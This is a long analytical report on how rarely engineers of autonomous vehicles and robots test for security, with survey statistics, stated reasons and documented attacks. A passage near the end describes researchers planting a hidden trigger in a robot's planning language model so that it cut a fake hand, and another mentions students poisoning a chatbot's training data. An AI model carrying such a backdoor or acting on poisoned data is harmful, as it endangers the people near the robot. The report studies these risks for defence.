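Few car engineers answered the 2019 survey. Perforce, a company that sells software development tools, surveys many more of them every year. Its *2025 State of Automotive Software Development Report* (2025) covers more than 650 respondents. Perforce collected their answers in the last quarter of 2024 with the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation, according to Rasti's *2025 State of Automotive Software Development* (2025).

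Perforce asked respondents to name their biggest concern in automotive software. Quality came first with 29%, followed by safety with 28% and security with 22%. Team productivity, testing and other concerns made up the rest. Each respondent gave one answer, so the 22% leaves out any developers who worried about security but worried more about something else.

A year earlier, security had been ahead of safety. The Eclipse Foundation (2024) reported 25% for security and 21% for safety, although Perforce later printed the safety figure as 22%. The order has changed more than once:

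| Edition | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Two editions before 2024, in order | about 43%, then 34% | about 22%, then 27% |
| 2024 | 21 or 22% | 25% |
| 2025 | 28% | 22% |
| 2026 | Second place | Third place |

The figures in the first row come from ITS Digest, which reported 34% for safety and 27% for security in one edition, down nine and up five from the previous edition. If those changes are in percentage points, the share choosing security stayed between 22 and 27% in every edition with a published figure, while the share choosing safety ranged from 21 to 43%. Security therefore took the lead in 2024 because the share choosing safety fell, even though the share choosing security was also slightly lower than in the earlier edition.

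Many of the votes that safety lost seem to have gone to quality. Perforce attributes quality's rise in 2024 to more respondents from Asia and the Pacific, who named it more often. According to the Eclipse Foundation, security was the leading concern in the other regions that year. By 2025, quality led in North America and Africa, and safety led in Europe. Such large changes in one year may reflect differences in who answered as much as changes in opinion.

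Chance matters too, even with 650 people. When respondents choose one answer from a list, the standard error of the difference between two shares, p and q, is:

√((p + q − (p − q)²)/n)

For 28% and 22% of 650 people, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 percentage points. Safety's lead of six points has a 95% interval from about half a point to 11 points, so it only just exceeds what chance could produce. If the 2024 survey had about as many respondents, security's lead of three or four points was well within the range of chance. Neither calculation allows for how Perforce recruited people.

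Developers who chose security in Perforce's survey were not always worried about an attack. When Perforce asked them to describe their concern, only 21% of them, or about 30 people, named unauthorised access to systems in or outside the vehicle. Slightly more chose a lack of skills in their team or the difficulty of meeting security requirements. Only about a quarter of all respondents said that their team designed systems for autonomous driving.

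Perforce's *2026 State of Automotive Software Development Report* (2026), based on a survey of about 450 people, again ranks quality as the biggest concern, at 27%, with safety somewhat ahead of security. Perforce's announcement (2026) also gives results for artificial intelligence in vehicles, where 54% were concerned about safety and 41% about security. These two shares already total 95% and are far higher than those for the biggest concern overall, so respondents could probably choose several answers. In both the 2025 and 2026 questions, about 1.3 people named safety for each person who named security, whereas in the 2019 survey, five people had checked safety for each one who had checked security.

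Perforce's surveys don't show how many people check for security flaws. The closest figure is in the 2026 announcement, where the company says that 55% of respondents use static analysis, in which a program searches source code for errors without running it, to help prevent vulnerabilities. Elsewhere in the announcement, Perforce says that the 55% use it to improve software quality. The same tools can do both, so a developer counted in the 55% could be reading only the warnings about crashes.

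Perforce sells static analysis tools and recommends its own products in its reports, so it has a reason to exaggerate concerns of every kind. It has less reason to favour one property over another, because it sells to customers who want safety as well as those who want security. Its commercial interest is therefore more likely to inflate the figures than to change their order.

In the security part of the 2026 survey, 38% of respondents named regulations that require approval of a vehicle's cybersecurity as their leading challenge. This suggests many of them have security work to do, whatever they named as their biggest worry. Perforce also reports comments that some carmakers leave security to their suppliers. If so, answers to a question about security checks would depend heavily on the respondent's employer.

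### What researchers study

Reviews of published research show what researchers study, so they reflect engineers' practice less directly. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) reviews 144 papers on how to test systems that learn from data. Of these, 93 concentrated on correctness and robustness, and only a few on privacy, efficiency or how easily people can interpret a model. The field was new, with 85% of the papers dating from 2016 or later. The review includes papers collected up to June 2019, the month the survey of engineers closed, so the two cover roughly the same period.

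The balance of topics in the review looks like the balance of boxes ticked in the survey, but the similarity is easy to overinterpret because researchers choose topics that are new, publishable and possible to study without access to a company's products. For example, a team can download an image classifier in minutes, but would have more trouble getting a warehouse vehicle and permission to attack its radio link.

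A review can also include only the papers its authors look for. Zhang and colleagues mention three earlier reviews of security in deep learning, in which testing was one technique among several. So researchers were studying attacks on learned components, but many published this work as security research. Robotics has a similar split. Mayoral-Vilches traces the first work on robot security to 2013 and describes several groups that published attacks and defences for ROS from 2016 onwards. Someone who read only the testing literature could miss most of it. Araujo and colleagues' review includes no measure of resistance to attack, which may reflect this split as much as a lack of interest.

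The study of test code is not fully independent of the review. When Openja and colleagues trained their team to label tests, they started from a list of properties in Zhang and colleagues' review. The list included security and privacy but had no separate entry for safety, which may be one reason safety is missing from the test-code results.

Research also concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the delivery vehicle's detector does. About 120 of the 144 papers dealt with it, while only one tested reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Engineers replacing the warehouse's rule-based planner with one trained by reinforcement learning would have found very little published advice in 2019 on testing any property, let alone security.

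### Where the sources disagree

| Source | Sample | What it measures | Result for security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues | 36 survey respondents, 2019 | Checks done | 11% checked it, compared with 56% for safety |
| Mayoral-Vilches | 52 ROS users, 2019 | Checks done and defences installed | 26% had assessments or audits, 36% had robot-specific defences |
| Openja and colleagues | 1,588 test cases from 11 projects | Checks done | 1.6% of tests in Apollo, and some tests in five of 11 projects |
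| Perforce, 2025 edition | Over 650 car software developers | Concern expressed | Biggest concern for 22%, compared with 28% for safety |
| Perforce, 2026 edition | About 450 car software developers | Concern expressed about AI in vehicles | 41%, compared with 54% for safety |
| Zhang and colleagues | 144 papers on testing machine learning | Research published | 93 papers centred on correctness and robustness |
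| Araujo and colleagues | 195 studies of robot testing | Research published | No measure of resistance to attack |

The share of engineers or projects that check security varies by source, from 11% of respondents in the 2019 survey to 26% of ROS users and 45% of the open-source projects. The figures differ partly because of small samples and partly because the sources measured different things. A single access test is enough to count a project among the 45%, while an audit takes more work. Even among the open-source projects, more than half have no security test in their public code.

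The gap between safety and security in the car surveys differs from the gap in the 2019 survey, and in 2024 security ranked ahead of safety in the car surveys. This could be because people worry about safety and security almost equally but do much more about safety. The industrial ROS users fit that pattern, since 93% of them thought their robots could be hacked. But the car surveys and the 2019 survey reached different people in different years, so establishing the pattern would require asking the same engineers what they worry about and what they check.

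Evidence from several sources suggests that security checks are uncommon. But only the 2019 survey, of those in the table, counts safety and security checks among the same people, so the evidence that security checks are far less common than safety checks still comes from just 36 people.

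## What reasons do engineers give for leaving security unchecked?

Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues did not ask the 32 people who left the security box blank why they did. Any explanation of the 11% has to come from other studies. Most of those cover people who work with machine learning in general, not people who build vehicles or robots, so their answers may not hold for a team like the delivery vehicle's.

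Large companies are also hard to reach. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups, after two multinationals had turned them down following internal risk assessments.

Much of this research concerns adversarial machine learning, which covers attacks that exploit how a model learns or makes decisions. Mislabelling the delivery vehicle's training pictures is such an attack, but forging a stop command is not, because the command never reaches the detector. Bieringer and colleagues found that people think about attacks on models very differently from ordinary security attacks. Thirteen of the 15 participants mentioned an ordinary defence such as encryption or passwords. Only eight mentioned something that would hinder an attack on a model, and they had often installed it for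 another purpose. Many doubted that attacks on models were a real threat, but nobody doubted ordinary break-ins in the same way. A reason for ignoring poisoned training data therefore may not apply to forged commands.

The six reasons below run from the best supported to the worst.

### Features and deadlines come first

Hermann, Peldszus and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners from 15 companies for *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features*. Several worked on cars or in manufacturing, one had experience of robotics and another of aerospace and defence, so the study is more relevant to autonomous systems than most. Twenty-two considered security important, but less so than functionality. Seven said that customers see no business value in it. In ten interviews, people said that limited budgets kept some companies from putting security ahead of features early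 on.

The researchers recruited people who had worked on security features and who presumably rate security higher than their colleagues do, which makes the 22 more convincing. However, the interviews were mainly about building features such as logins and encryption, and a company could build few such features and still test them well.

In Bieringer and colleagues' study of start-ups, 14 people reported which goals were on their company's checklist for artificial intelligence. Thirteen named performance, seven privacy, six security and four fairness. The gap between performance and security resembles the one in the 2019 survey, although the 14 people came from only ten companies and none is known to have built an autonomous system. The interviews are also from about the same time. The paper dates them to 2019, but they were held online because of the pandemic, so 2020 is more likely.

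Time and money constrain even safety work. In *System Safety Practice*, Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2019) report a 2017 survey of 124 safety practitioners, many from aerospace and the car industry. Of those who answered a question about economic factors, 36% said these often strongly influenced how their organisations handled hazards. The typical respondent also said that schedule pressure seriously harmed safety work. If deadlines harm safety work even among people employed to do it, they probably harm security work too, though the survey didn't ask about security.

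Some engineers expect security to make the product worse. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked 12 professionals in security and machine learning what they thought security measures would affect most. About two thirds chose the model's accuracy, and the rest chose its speed or overall performance. Their worry has some basis, since defences often make a model more robust but less accurate, according to Appel's (2025) review of earlier research, *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*. If the delivery vehicle's engineers trained the detector to resist doctored pictures, it might miss more people in ordinary ones, making the vehicle more secure but less safe. That is a reason to hesitate before adding a defence, but not to skip testing whether the vehicle needs one.

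### No customer or requirement asks for it

Nineteen of the 26 people whom Hermann and colleagues interviewed said that projects usually start without security requirements. The other seven didn't raise the matter. Customers know they want protection but can rarely say against what. One customer "wanted security" for a medical device that didn't store data on a network or communicate over one, but couldn't name an attack the device should resist.

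Eighteen of the 26 participants said that once the basic security features are in place, customers' wishes largely determine which others get priority. Participants whose customers did not take security seriously were less likely to carry out threat modelling, also called threat analysis.

Verification cannot reveal that a requirement is missing. If the delivery vehicle's contract covers deliveries per hour and stopping distances but not forged commands, the vehicle can pass every verification test even if anyone nearby can operate its emergency stop. Validation should catch the omission, because the staff need a vehicle that only the supervisor can restart, but only if someone thinks to ask about that need.

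This reason ranks below competition from features because the evidence for it comes mainly from one study. However, it is supported by a comparison that the other reasons lack. Participants from regulated industries described the opposite experience, and those in the car industry and banking said their projects started with a definite list of security features drawn from laws and standards.

### Skills and tools are missing

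Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. In some organisations, one person did both jobs. Twenty-two of 25 organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems and wanted guidance. This count excludes three government bodies that did not answer satisfactorily. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, presumably by mistake. Only five of the 28 claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning.

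The figure of 22 organisations lacking tools may be weaker evidence than it looks. Kumar and colleagues also report that 22 organisations do not secure their machine learning systems, while three do. They may have asked the same organisations two questions, or they may have counted one answer as both. If they counted one answer as both, organisations that had done nothing could have been describing that as a lack of tools.

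None of the 28 organisations made a physical product such as a car or drone, which may be why none chose attacks through physical objects as the greatest threat to its business, while ten chose data poisoning. A warehouse operator might rank the threats differently, since an object that hides a person from a delivery vehicle's camera could cause an injury.

Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, also found low awareness among machine learning practitioners. According to Appel, almost two thirds of their participants rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of four common types of attack. Later papers disagree about the number of participants, with Kakkad and colleagues giving 72 and *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) giving 83. The 24% fits either number (17 of 72 or 20 of 83),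 with a 95% Wilson interval of about 15 to 35%. Kakkad and colleagues also describe the study as interviews, but it was an online survey.

Engineers seem to leave security unchecked partly because they have had little exposure to it. Kakkad and colleagues cite 21 earlier interviews in which a main obstacle to awareness was unfamiliarity with attacks and with tools for studying them. Appel also blames universities for teaching future practitioners too little about the subject.

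These findings all concern attacks on models, so they apply more to the delivery vehicle's detector than to its radio. Hermann and colleagues' interviews cover ordinary security, where the difficulty lies more in security-specific testing. Twenty-five of the 26 participants said that security features were often tested, but mostly by the same unit and integration tests as everything else. Those tests can show that a login works, much like the security tests in Apollo. Participants mentioned techniques designed for security in fewer than half of the interviews. They mentioned penetration testing in nine, usually describing it as cumbersome and ineffective.

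An engineer who has seen only disappointing penetration tests has a reason not to order another, but it is a poor reason if the testers lacked the right skills. Someone who usually tests websites might find nothing wrong with the delivery vehicle because he doesn't know how to send it a radio command.

### Security is someone else's job

Four of the 15 people Bieringer and colleagues interviewed saw attacks on their models as someone else's responsibility. One said such attacks were for other teams to deal with, and another thought the weak point would be the client's systems.

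Others relied on suppliers. One organisation that bought machine learning as an online service told Kumar and colleagues that it expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Many security analysts assumed that popular toolkits for building models, such as TensorFlow, had already been shown to withstand attacks. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the analysts, used to conventional software libraries, expected large companies to have tested these toolkits just as thoroughly. In Hermann and colleagues' study, 20 of 26 participants said their companies relied on the secure practices of frameworks and service providers. One project manager admitted that it was impossible to know what went on inside them, and only hoped they followed good practice.

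Relying on a supplier is often sensible, because a large supplier can afford better security specialists than a small robot maker. But a supplier can't test how its customers put the parts together. Suppose the delivery vehicle's radio module can attach a secret code to each command, but the engineers never switch this feature on. The vehicle would accept forged commands even though the supplier's tests showed that the feature works.

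Hermann and colleagues' interviews also contain evidence against this explanation. Of the 26 participants, 23 said that ordinary developers build security features as part of their everyday work, and only four interviews mentioned security engineers with deep expertise. Many of these companies may have no separate team to check security. If the same is true of companies that build autonomous systems, unseen work by specialists can explain fewer of the blank boxes in the 2019 survey. However, large space projects probably accounted for many of those boxes, and they are more likely to have such specialists.

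### Nobody would attack it, or nobody could

Seven of the 15 people in Bieringer and colleagues' study doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability to attack their models. One who worked in medicine could not see what anyone would gain from fooling the company's model. Another was not concerned about poisoned data because the company had seen few attempts. A security analyst told Kumar and colleagues that attacks on machine learning seemed "futuristic" compared with everyday threats such as fraudulent emails. But one participant in Bieringer and colleagues' study, who worked in cybersecurity, had seen plenty of criminals commit fraud by exploiting gaps in AI systems, probably without knowing that researchers had a name for it.

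Past accidents give safety engineers little reason to think about attackers. Before surveying safety practitioners, Gleirscher and Nyokabi examined more than 370 accident and incident reports published between 2000 and 2016, mostly from aviation, roads and railways. None listed a security problem as the root cause. The practitioners surveyed agreed that accidents help them argue for safety measures, so it is probably harder to get money to address a danger with no recorded accidents. Gleirscher and Nyokabi also found that the reports often left out subtle causes, so the reports may have missed some attacks.

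Engineers might also leave security unchecked because they believe that outsiders, whatever their motive, cannot get into the system or understand it. They might think this of a spacecraft with its own radio link or a vehicle on a private network. There is very little evidence on how common this belief is. The closest example is the medical device in Hermann and colleagues' interviews. Only a doctor could get at it and it had no network connection, so its isolation was a fair argument for leaving security unchecked. The argument fails for the delivery vehicle, because it takes orders by radio and its likely attackers include people who work in the building.

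The studies here include some people from aerospace, but none reports what spacecraft developers as a group think about security. This gap matters because so many respondents to the 2019 survey worked in the space sector.

Isolation is also becoming rarer. Abrahamsson, Botterweck and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Secure DevOps Approach for Cyber-Physical Systems*, surveyed 33 European companies working on systems that combine software and physical machinery, including cars, aircraft and medical equipment. The survey found that growing internet connectivity had exposed these systems to more attacks. Engineers who trained on unconnected machines may still be relying on isolation to protect systems that are now connected.

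### Fixes cost too much once a system is approved

Among the 33 companies, respondents in the car industry also said that dealing with security problems after development was expensive and slow. Those in aerospace reported that development activities, including certification, could account for 35 to 80% of the cost of developing a product, and a change that requires a new certificate adds to that cost.

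If a penetration test in the delivery vehicle's final month showed that the radio could not handle secret keys, the engineers would have to fit a different radio, repeat the stopping trials and seek approval again. A manager who foresees this work might prefer not to order the test.

However, nobody in the study gave this as a reason for leaving security unchecked. Abrahamsson and colleagues asked what companies needed to combine security with DevOps, a way of working in which the same organisation develops, releases and maintains software in rapid cycles. They did not ask why anyone left security out. All 33 companies were involved in a European research initiative, so they may have been more interested in the subject than most companies.

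If late fixes are expensive, engineers have as much reason to test early as to leave security unchecked. One respondent described a slow shift from penetration tests shortly before release to earlier code reviews. When Kakkad and colleagues asked 12 professionals what matters in adopting defences, the professionals rated money below ethics and convenience. They may have answered this way because ethics sounds better than money and few engineers control a budget. The expense of late fixes is well documented in industries that build autonomous systems, but we can only guess whether it affects security checks, so this reason ranks last.

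### Safety engineers who already expect the problem

If engineers neglected security mainly because they didn't know that it mattered, those who did know should be dealing with it. Gleirscher and Nyokabi's survey suggests that knowing is not enough. Ninety-five safety practitioners responded to statements about safety and security, and the typical respondent agreed with each of these:

- Security is a prerequisite for safety.
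- Assuring safety requires assuring security.
- A lack of collaboration between safety and security engineers is hazardous.
- The two groups rarely interact when setting requirements or assuring the system.

The typical respondent neither agreed nor disagreed with the reverse statement, that safety is a prerequisite for security. Respondents therefore seem not to have simply agreed with whatever they read, as people tend to do in questionnaires.

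Only four respondents were familiar with threat analysis methods, compared with 90 who knew methods for studying how parts fail. Four may be an undercount, because Gleirscher and Nyokabi added categories to some questions based on answers that respondents had typed in themselves. If threat analysis was one of these categories, the count leaves out people who knew the methods but didn't think to mention them. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that many safety engineers recognise a danger they have no training to investigate.

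The delivery vehicle's safety engineer may already understand that a forged start command could make the vehicle crush a mechanic. To test for this, she needs someone who can try to forge the command, time to run the test, and the authority to delay the launch if the forgery succeeds. Teaching her about the dangers of hacking would not provide any of these. The industrial robot users whom Mayoral-Vilches surveyed were in a similar position, since almost all of them already believed that an attack was possible.

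The machine learning staff in the other studies seem to have a different problem. Many had not heard of the attacks or didn't believe in them. One project could have both problems if its detector team doesn't know about poisoned training data and its safety team knows about forged commands but has never met a security engineer.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

The reasons engineers give in interviews may not be what stopped them from checking security. An engineer may blame a lack of tools that nobody on the project would have used, or blame customers because that is more comfortable than admitting a lack of interest. To show that something is a cause, researchers have to compare people or projects that differ in it and see whether their security work differs too. Ideally they would run an experiment, such as giving half of a company's vehicle teams a written security requirement and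 comparing how many security tests each half runs. None of these studies ran such an experiment, but some make weaker comparisons.

Hermann and colleagues' participants, including some who had worked in several industries, reported that developers had to give security features a higher priority where laws and standards demanded them. Differences in personality or training can't easily explain the contrast when the same person is describing both situations. Other differences between industries could, such as the greater risk of deaths from a hacked car than from a hacked property website. The researchers also relied on what participants told them and did not measure how much checking took place.

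*Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a survey of 139 practitioners, links the number of defences an organisation has to its exposure to threats or its expected likelihood of becoming a target. This fits the idea that people neglect security when they expect no attack. But the influence could run the other way, because an organisation that installs monitoring will notice attacks that others miss. The survey also counted defences, which a company can install without testing.

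Kakkad and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to check whether people's concern about attacks on machine learning is related to their background. They found a link with education (p = 0.017) and work experience (p = 0.035) in security, but not with education (p = 0.101) or work experience (p = 0.056) in machine learning. They conclude that security expertise makes people more concerned and that machine learning expertise does not.

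Twelve people are too few to support that conclusion. Ten of them had worked in machine learning, leaving two for comparison, so the test could have detected little except an extreme difference. The p-values for work experience in the two fields, 0.035 and 0.056, are almost the same but fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold. The researchers also ran six such tests, which increases the risk that one of them will look significant by chance. A standard correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving about 0.008, and neither security result meets it. One result for experience in privacy does, at 0.001, but the table seems to list it under work experience, while in the text it is linked to education. All six tests measured concern, which may have little effect in practice, as the example of the safety practitioners shows.

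The other four hypotheses were about what people do and value, and the researchers judged them from the answers without such tests:

- They had expected professionals to learn about attacks from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems, but none of the 12 mentioned these.
- They found no support for the idea that companies' current policies protect machine learning properly.
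- The answers were consistent with the idea that technical factors, above all accuracy, affect whether companies adopt security measures.
- The answers were also consistent with a role for non-technical factors such as ethics and convenience.

In a second study, which was closer to an experiment, Kakkad and colleagues gave 15 students two short contests of this kind. In one, students had to poison the training data of a bakery's chatbot until it mistook one product for another. Afterwards, more of the students disagreed that machine learning and security are unrelated. However, the study had no comparison group, and the students were volunteers who were already enthusiastic about security or such contests. The exercise may have changed what they thought, but nobody followed them into their jobs, so it is unknown whether they will test more systems as a result.

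The best example of a change in practice, rather than opinion, comes from ordinary software. In January 2002, after a worm had exploited an error in its web server, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months and paired security experts with developers to fix known flaws. This work led to a company-wide procedure for secure development. Kumar and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, say that reported vulnerabilities then fell by 45% between two versions of Windows and by 91% between two versions of its database software. These figures compare different products, and the number of flaws people report depends partly on how hard they look. Microsoft had also given its developers time, expert help and a procedure to follow, so the fall does not show which of these they had been missing.

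## Are attacks on autonomous systems common enough to matter?

Engineers who doubt that anyone would attack their systems may be right. If accidents injure people every week and attacks rarely do, a team with limited time protects more people by working on performance and safety than on security. If so, the 11% in the 2019 survey would reflect sensible priorities.

### The case for the engineers

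In *Robot Hazards*, Alzola Kirschgens, Zamalloa Ugarte and colleagues (2018) collected figures on deaths and injuries involving robots. They worked for Alias Robotics and wanted manufacturers to put security first, but the harm they could count came from accidents. American workplace safety records show at least 33 deaths and injuries from industrial robots over about 30 years. A 2013 study put accidents with industrial robots in Germany at more than 100 a year. At that rate, Germany would pass the American total in four months, so the American count probably covers only serious cases. Another study linked surgical robots to at least 144 deaths and more than 1,000 injuries between 2000 and 2013.

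Few of these machines were autonomous. A surgeon steers a surgical robot, for example, and a welding arm repeats the same movement all day. But the accident reports that Gleirscher and Nyokabi examined support the same conclusion, because none of them gave a security problem as the root cause.

The accidents also happened despite decades of safety engineering. Attacks seem rare even though few engineers check for security weaknesses, which suggests that few people want to attack robots. A criminal who can get into a warehouse's network would probably rather lock its accounts and demand a ransom than drive a delivery vehicle into a shelf.

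The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems since 2021. Dividing the number of those crashes by the number of known attacks would give a large ratio, but it wouldn't be meaningful because the two are recorded differently. Companies report crashes whoever was at fault, including those in which another driver hits a stationary automated car. An attack enters the public record only if somebody detects it, recognises it as an attack and publishes it. The counts also use different units, since a crash involves particular cars on a particular day, while a published flaw may affect a million cars and hurt nobody. An attack that causes a crash would also appear among the reported crashes, perhaps with no sign that it was an attack.

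### Flaws, demonstrations, attacks and injuries

Lists of robot security incidents often mix reported flaws with real attacks. VicOne, a security company, says it has tracked more than 20 public "incidents and vulnerability disclosures" in 18 months, but that total doesn't show how many were attacks. The record is easier to judge when divided into four classes: reported vulnerabilities, attacks demonstrated by researchers, attacks in the field, and physical harm from attacks.

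#### Vulnerabilities reported

This is by far the largest class. A database launched in December 2026 by a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON contains 255 records of flaws specific to robots, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). An attacker could use 167 of these flaws over a network without logging in or waiting for a user to do anything. Only 127 had a confirmed fix. The group judged that 81 could have serious physical effects, but said that this was its own analysis and not a count of attacks. VicOne, which helped build the database, benefits from concern about such flaws.

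The Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams, is one of the products with reported flaws. Anyone connected to its internal Wi-Fi could steer it, watch through its cameras and send commands, including the emergency stop, without a password. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, reported no fix. The weakness closely resembles the one in the delivery vehicle's emergency stop.

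A reported flaw may be hard to exploit. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes a weakness in how Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, protects its software updates. The weakness appeared to affect every product the company then sold, but nobody had published a way to get an altered update onto a robot.

#### Attacks demonstrated by researchers

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek worked with *Wired* to show that they could take control of a Jeep Cherokee remotely. They reached the car's more vital functions through its entertainment system's mobile connection, according to CIO's *Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles after Jeep hack*. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. Its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, warned that unauthorised access could cause "undesired vehicle behavior(s)", distract the driver and lead to a crash without warning.

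Engineers can cite the Jeep in their own defence. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns* reports that the company said there had been no real incident of unauthorised remote hacking of its vehicles. But CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, noted that the cars' safety systems would reduce the effects of such an attack without completely preventing it. Unlike the delivery vehicle, the Jeep also had a driver who could try to take over.

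More recent cases involve robots. In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme disclosed two ways to gain full control of the Unitree G1 humanoid robot, one of which starts over Bluetooth. The Hacker News reported in *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) that no fixed version of the robot's software had been confirmed. Unitree released an update on 1 September that reportedly blocks the Bluetooth attack, though Laflamme had not checked it himself.

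Researchers at Binghamton University planted a hidden trigger word in a language model that plans a robot's actions. When asked to cut an apple in a sentence containing the trigger, the robot cut a fake hand instead, according to Head Topics' *Researchers Warn AI Hacked Robots Can Attack Users, Develop Defense*. The demonstration matters most to companies that use another developer's model, because they may never learn what it was trained on. It doesn't show that anyone has planted such a trigger in a commercial robot.

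One case falls between a demonstration and an attack in the field. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer with no hostile purpose, wanted to steer his DJI robot vacuum with a game controller. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries and gave him access to live camera feeds from strangers' homes.

#### Attacks in the field

The drone survey *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) lists two incidents from 2011. In one, software that records keystrokes infected a drone control station on the ground in Nevada, with no known loss of classified information. In the other, Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone.

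Nobody has confirmed how Iran did it. Many suspect that Iran interfered with satellite navigation by jamming, which drowns out the satellites' signals, and spoofing, which replaces them with false ones. Researchers later showed that spoofing could hijack a drone, which makes this explanation possible but doesn't confirm it.

#### Physical harm

The one death in the same survey occurred in 2012, when an S-100 unmanned helicopter crashed into its ground control van during testing in Incheon, South Korea, killing an engineer and injuring two remote pilots. The survey attributes the crash to GPS jamming by an unknown attacker. Jamming can cover a wide area, so the person responsible may not have known that the helicopter was there. Engineers could also have prepared for this danger without thinking about attackers, by testing what the helicopter did when it lost its GPS signal. The case therefore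 supports more robustness testing at least as clearly as more security testing.

None of these cases involves a spacecraft, although many of the 2019 respondents worked in the space industry. The lack of reported cases is poor evidence that spacecraft are safe from attack, because operators have few reasons to publicise a break-in and outsiders have little chance of examining the hardware.

### How many practitioners have seen an attack?

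Public cases can't show how often attacks go unpublished. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse et al., 2022) therefore surveyed 139 practitioners on whether they had ever experienced "a circumvention of AI based workflows, products or systems". Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes.

Only five of them, or 3.6% of the sample, described attacks on machine learning (95% Wilson interval about 1.5 to 8%). Nine others gave too little detail to classify, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary attacks, such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency.

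Two of the five described vehicles whose image recognition errors had led to dangerous path planning, but the respondents doubted that the errors were deliberate. That leaves three people out of 139, or about 2%. One said that job applicants had gamed a recruitment system, and another wrote vaguely of models retrained to give false outputs. The third said that staff at a partner company, who felt threatened by automation, had stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. The delivery vehicle's pedestrian detector depends on this kind of labelling.

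These percentages are shares of people, not systems, and the question set no time period, so they are not yearly incident rates. Eight people reported more than four circumventions each, but each person is counted once. The researchers acknowledge that they may have underestimated attacks because the sample included 35 academics without industry experience. They conclude that security incidents specific to machine learning are less common than ordinary ones, which supports the engineers on the detector but not on the radio.

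Newer sources do not provide a better rate. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) draws on 1,130 entries in the AI Incident Database up to December 2024, but the database covers every kind of harm from AI, including discrimination and misinformation. Journalists, researchers and members of the public submit the cases, so the database also depends on what they notice. Appel repeats a claim that attacks on machine learning are far more frequent than many practitioners realise, but gives no figure.

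### Attacks that nobody notices

The two vehicle replies in Grosse and colleagues' survey illustrate how any count of attacks may miss some that look like ordinary faults. When a detector misses a pedestrian, its engineers look for poor training images or a dirty lens, and they may find nothing that distinguishes sabotage from error. A forged stop command can be just as hard to identify if the delivery vehicle's log records only that a stop command arrived. Staff can't tell it from one the supervisor sent, and they will probably blame the radio.

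Fiat Chrysler's statement about its cars has a similar weakness, because a company can rule out only the attacks it can detect. One of the flaws in the Vision 60 would let a second person join the operator's session without the operator noticing.

Unnoticed attacks could more plausibly explain the lack of recorded spying and disruption than the lack of recorded deaths, because deaths are investigated, although investigators may not look for an intruder. Engineers can also fairly object that the possibility of unnoticed attacks could be used to justify any amount of spending. Recording where each command came from and investigating unexplained stops would cost less, and would replace some of the speculation with a count of attacks.

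### One flaw in 10,000 vehicles

A software flaw affects every vehicle that runs the same software, whereas worn brakes and loose cables usually affect one vehicle at a time. This is why a demonstration on one Jeep led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) describes a flaw in software shared by at least four Unitree models. Hackaday's *Unitree humanoid robot exploit looks like a bad one* (2025) reports that an infected robot could infect others within wireless range. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing one of the affected models, according to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*.

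Suppose a manufacturer has 10,000 delivery vehicles in use (all numbers in this example are invented). Each vehicle has a one in 10,000 chance per day of a sensor fault that makes it drive dangerously, and a fault in one vehicle doesn't make a fault in another more likely. All 10,000 also share a flaw in their radio software. In any year, there is a 1% chance that someone uses that flaw to take over the whole fleet for a day.

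| | Independent faults | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous vehicles per year, on average | 10,000 × 1/10,000 × 365 = 365 | 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 |
| What happens in most years | About one dangerous vehicle a day | Nothing |
| Chance per year of a day with ten or more dangerous vehicles | About 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Dangerous vehicles on the day of an attack | Not applicable | 10,000 |

On average, independent faults produce more than three times as many dangerous vehicles as the shared flaw. If one dangerous vehicle in 100 injures somebody, faults injure between three and four people a year. An attack would injure 100 people at the same ratio, but because the chance of one is 1% per year, the average is one injury a year. On these numbers, the engineers are right to spend most of their time on sensors.

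An attacker, however, can choose the busiest hour and send vehicles towards people. If one captured vehicle in 20 injures somebody, the attack injures 500 people in a day and averages five injuries a year, more than the faults do. The two risks are equal when the share of captured vehicles that injure somebody, r, satisfies:

0.01 × 10,000 × r = 3.65

This gives r = 3.65%, or about one vehicle in 27. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how likely an attack is and how much harm each captured vehicle does. Engineers have little evidence on either. Averages also don't distinguish between a few injuries spread over a year, which local hospitals can treat, and 500 injuries on one day.

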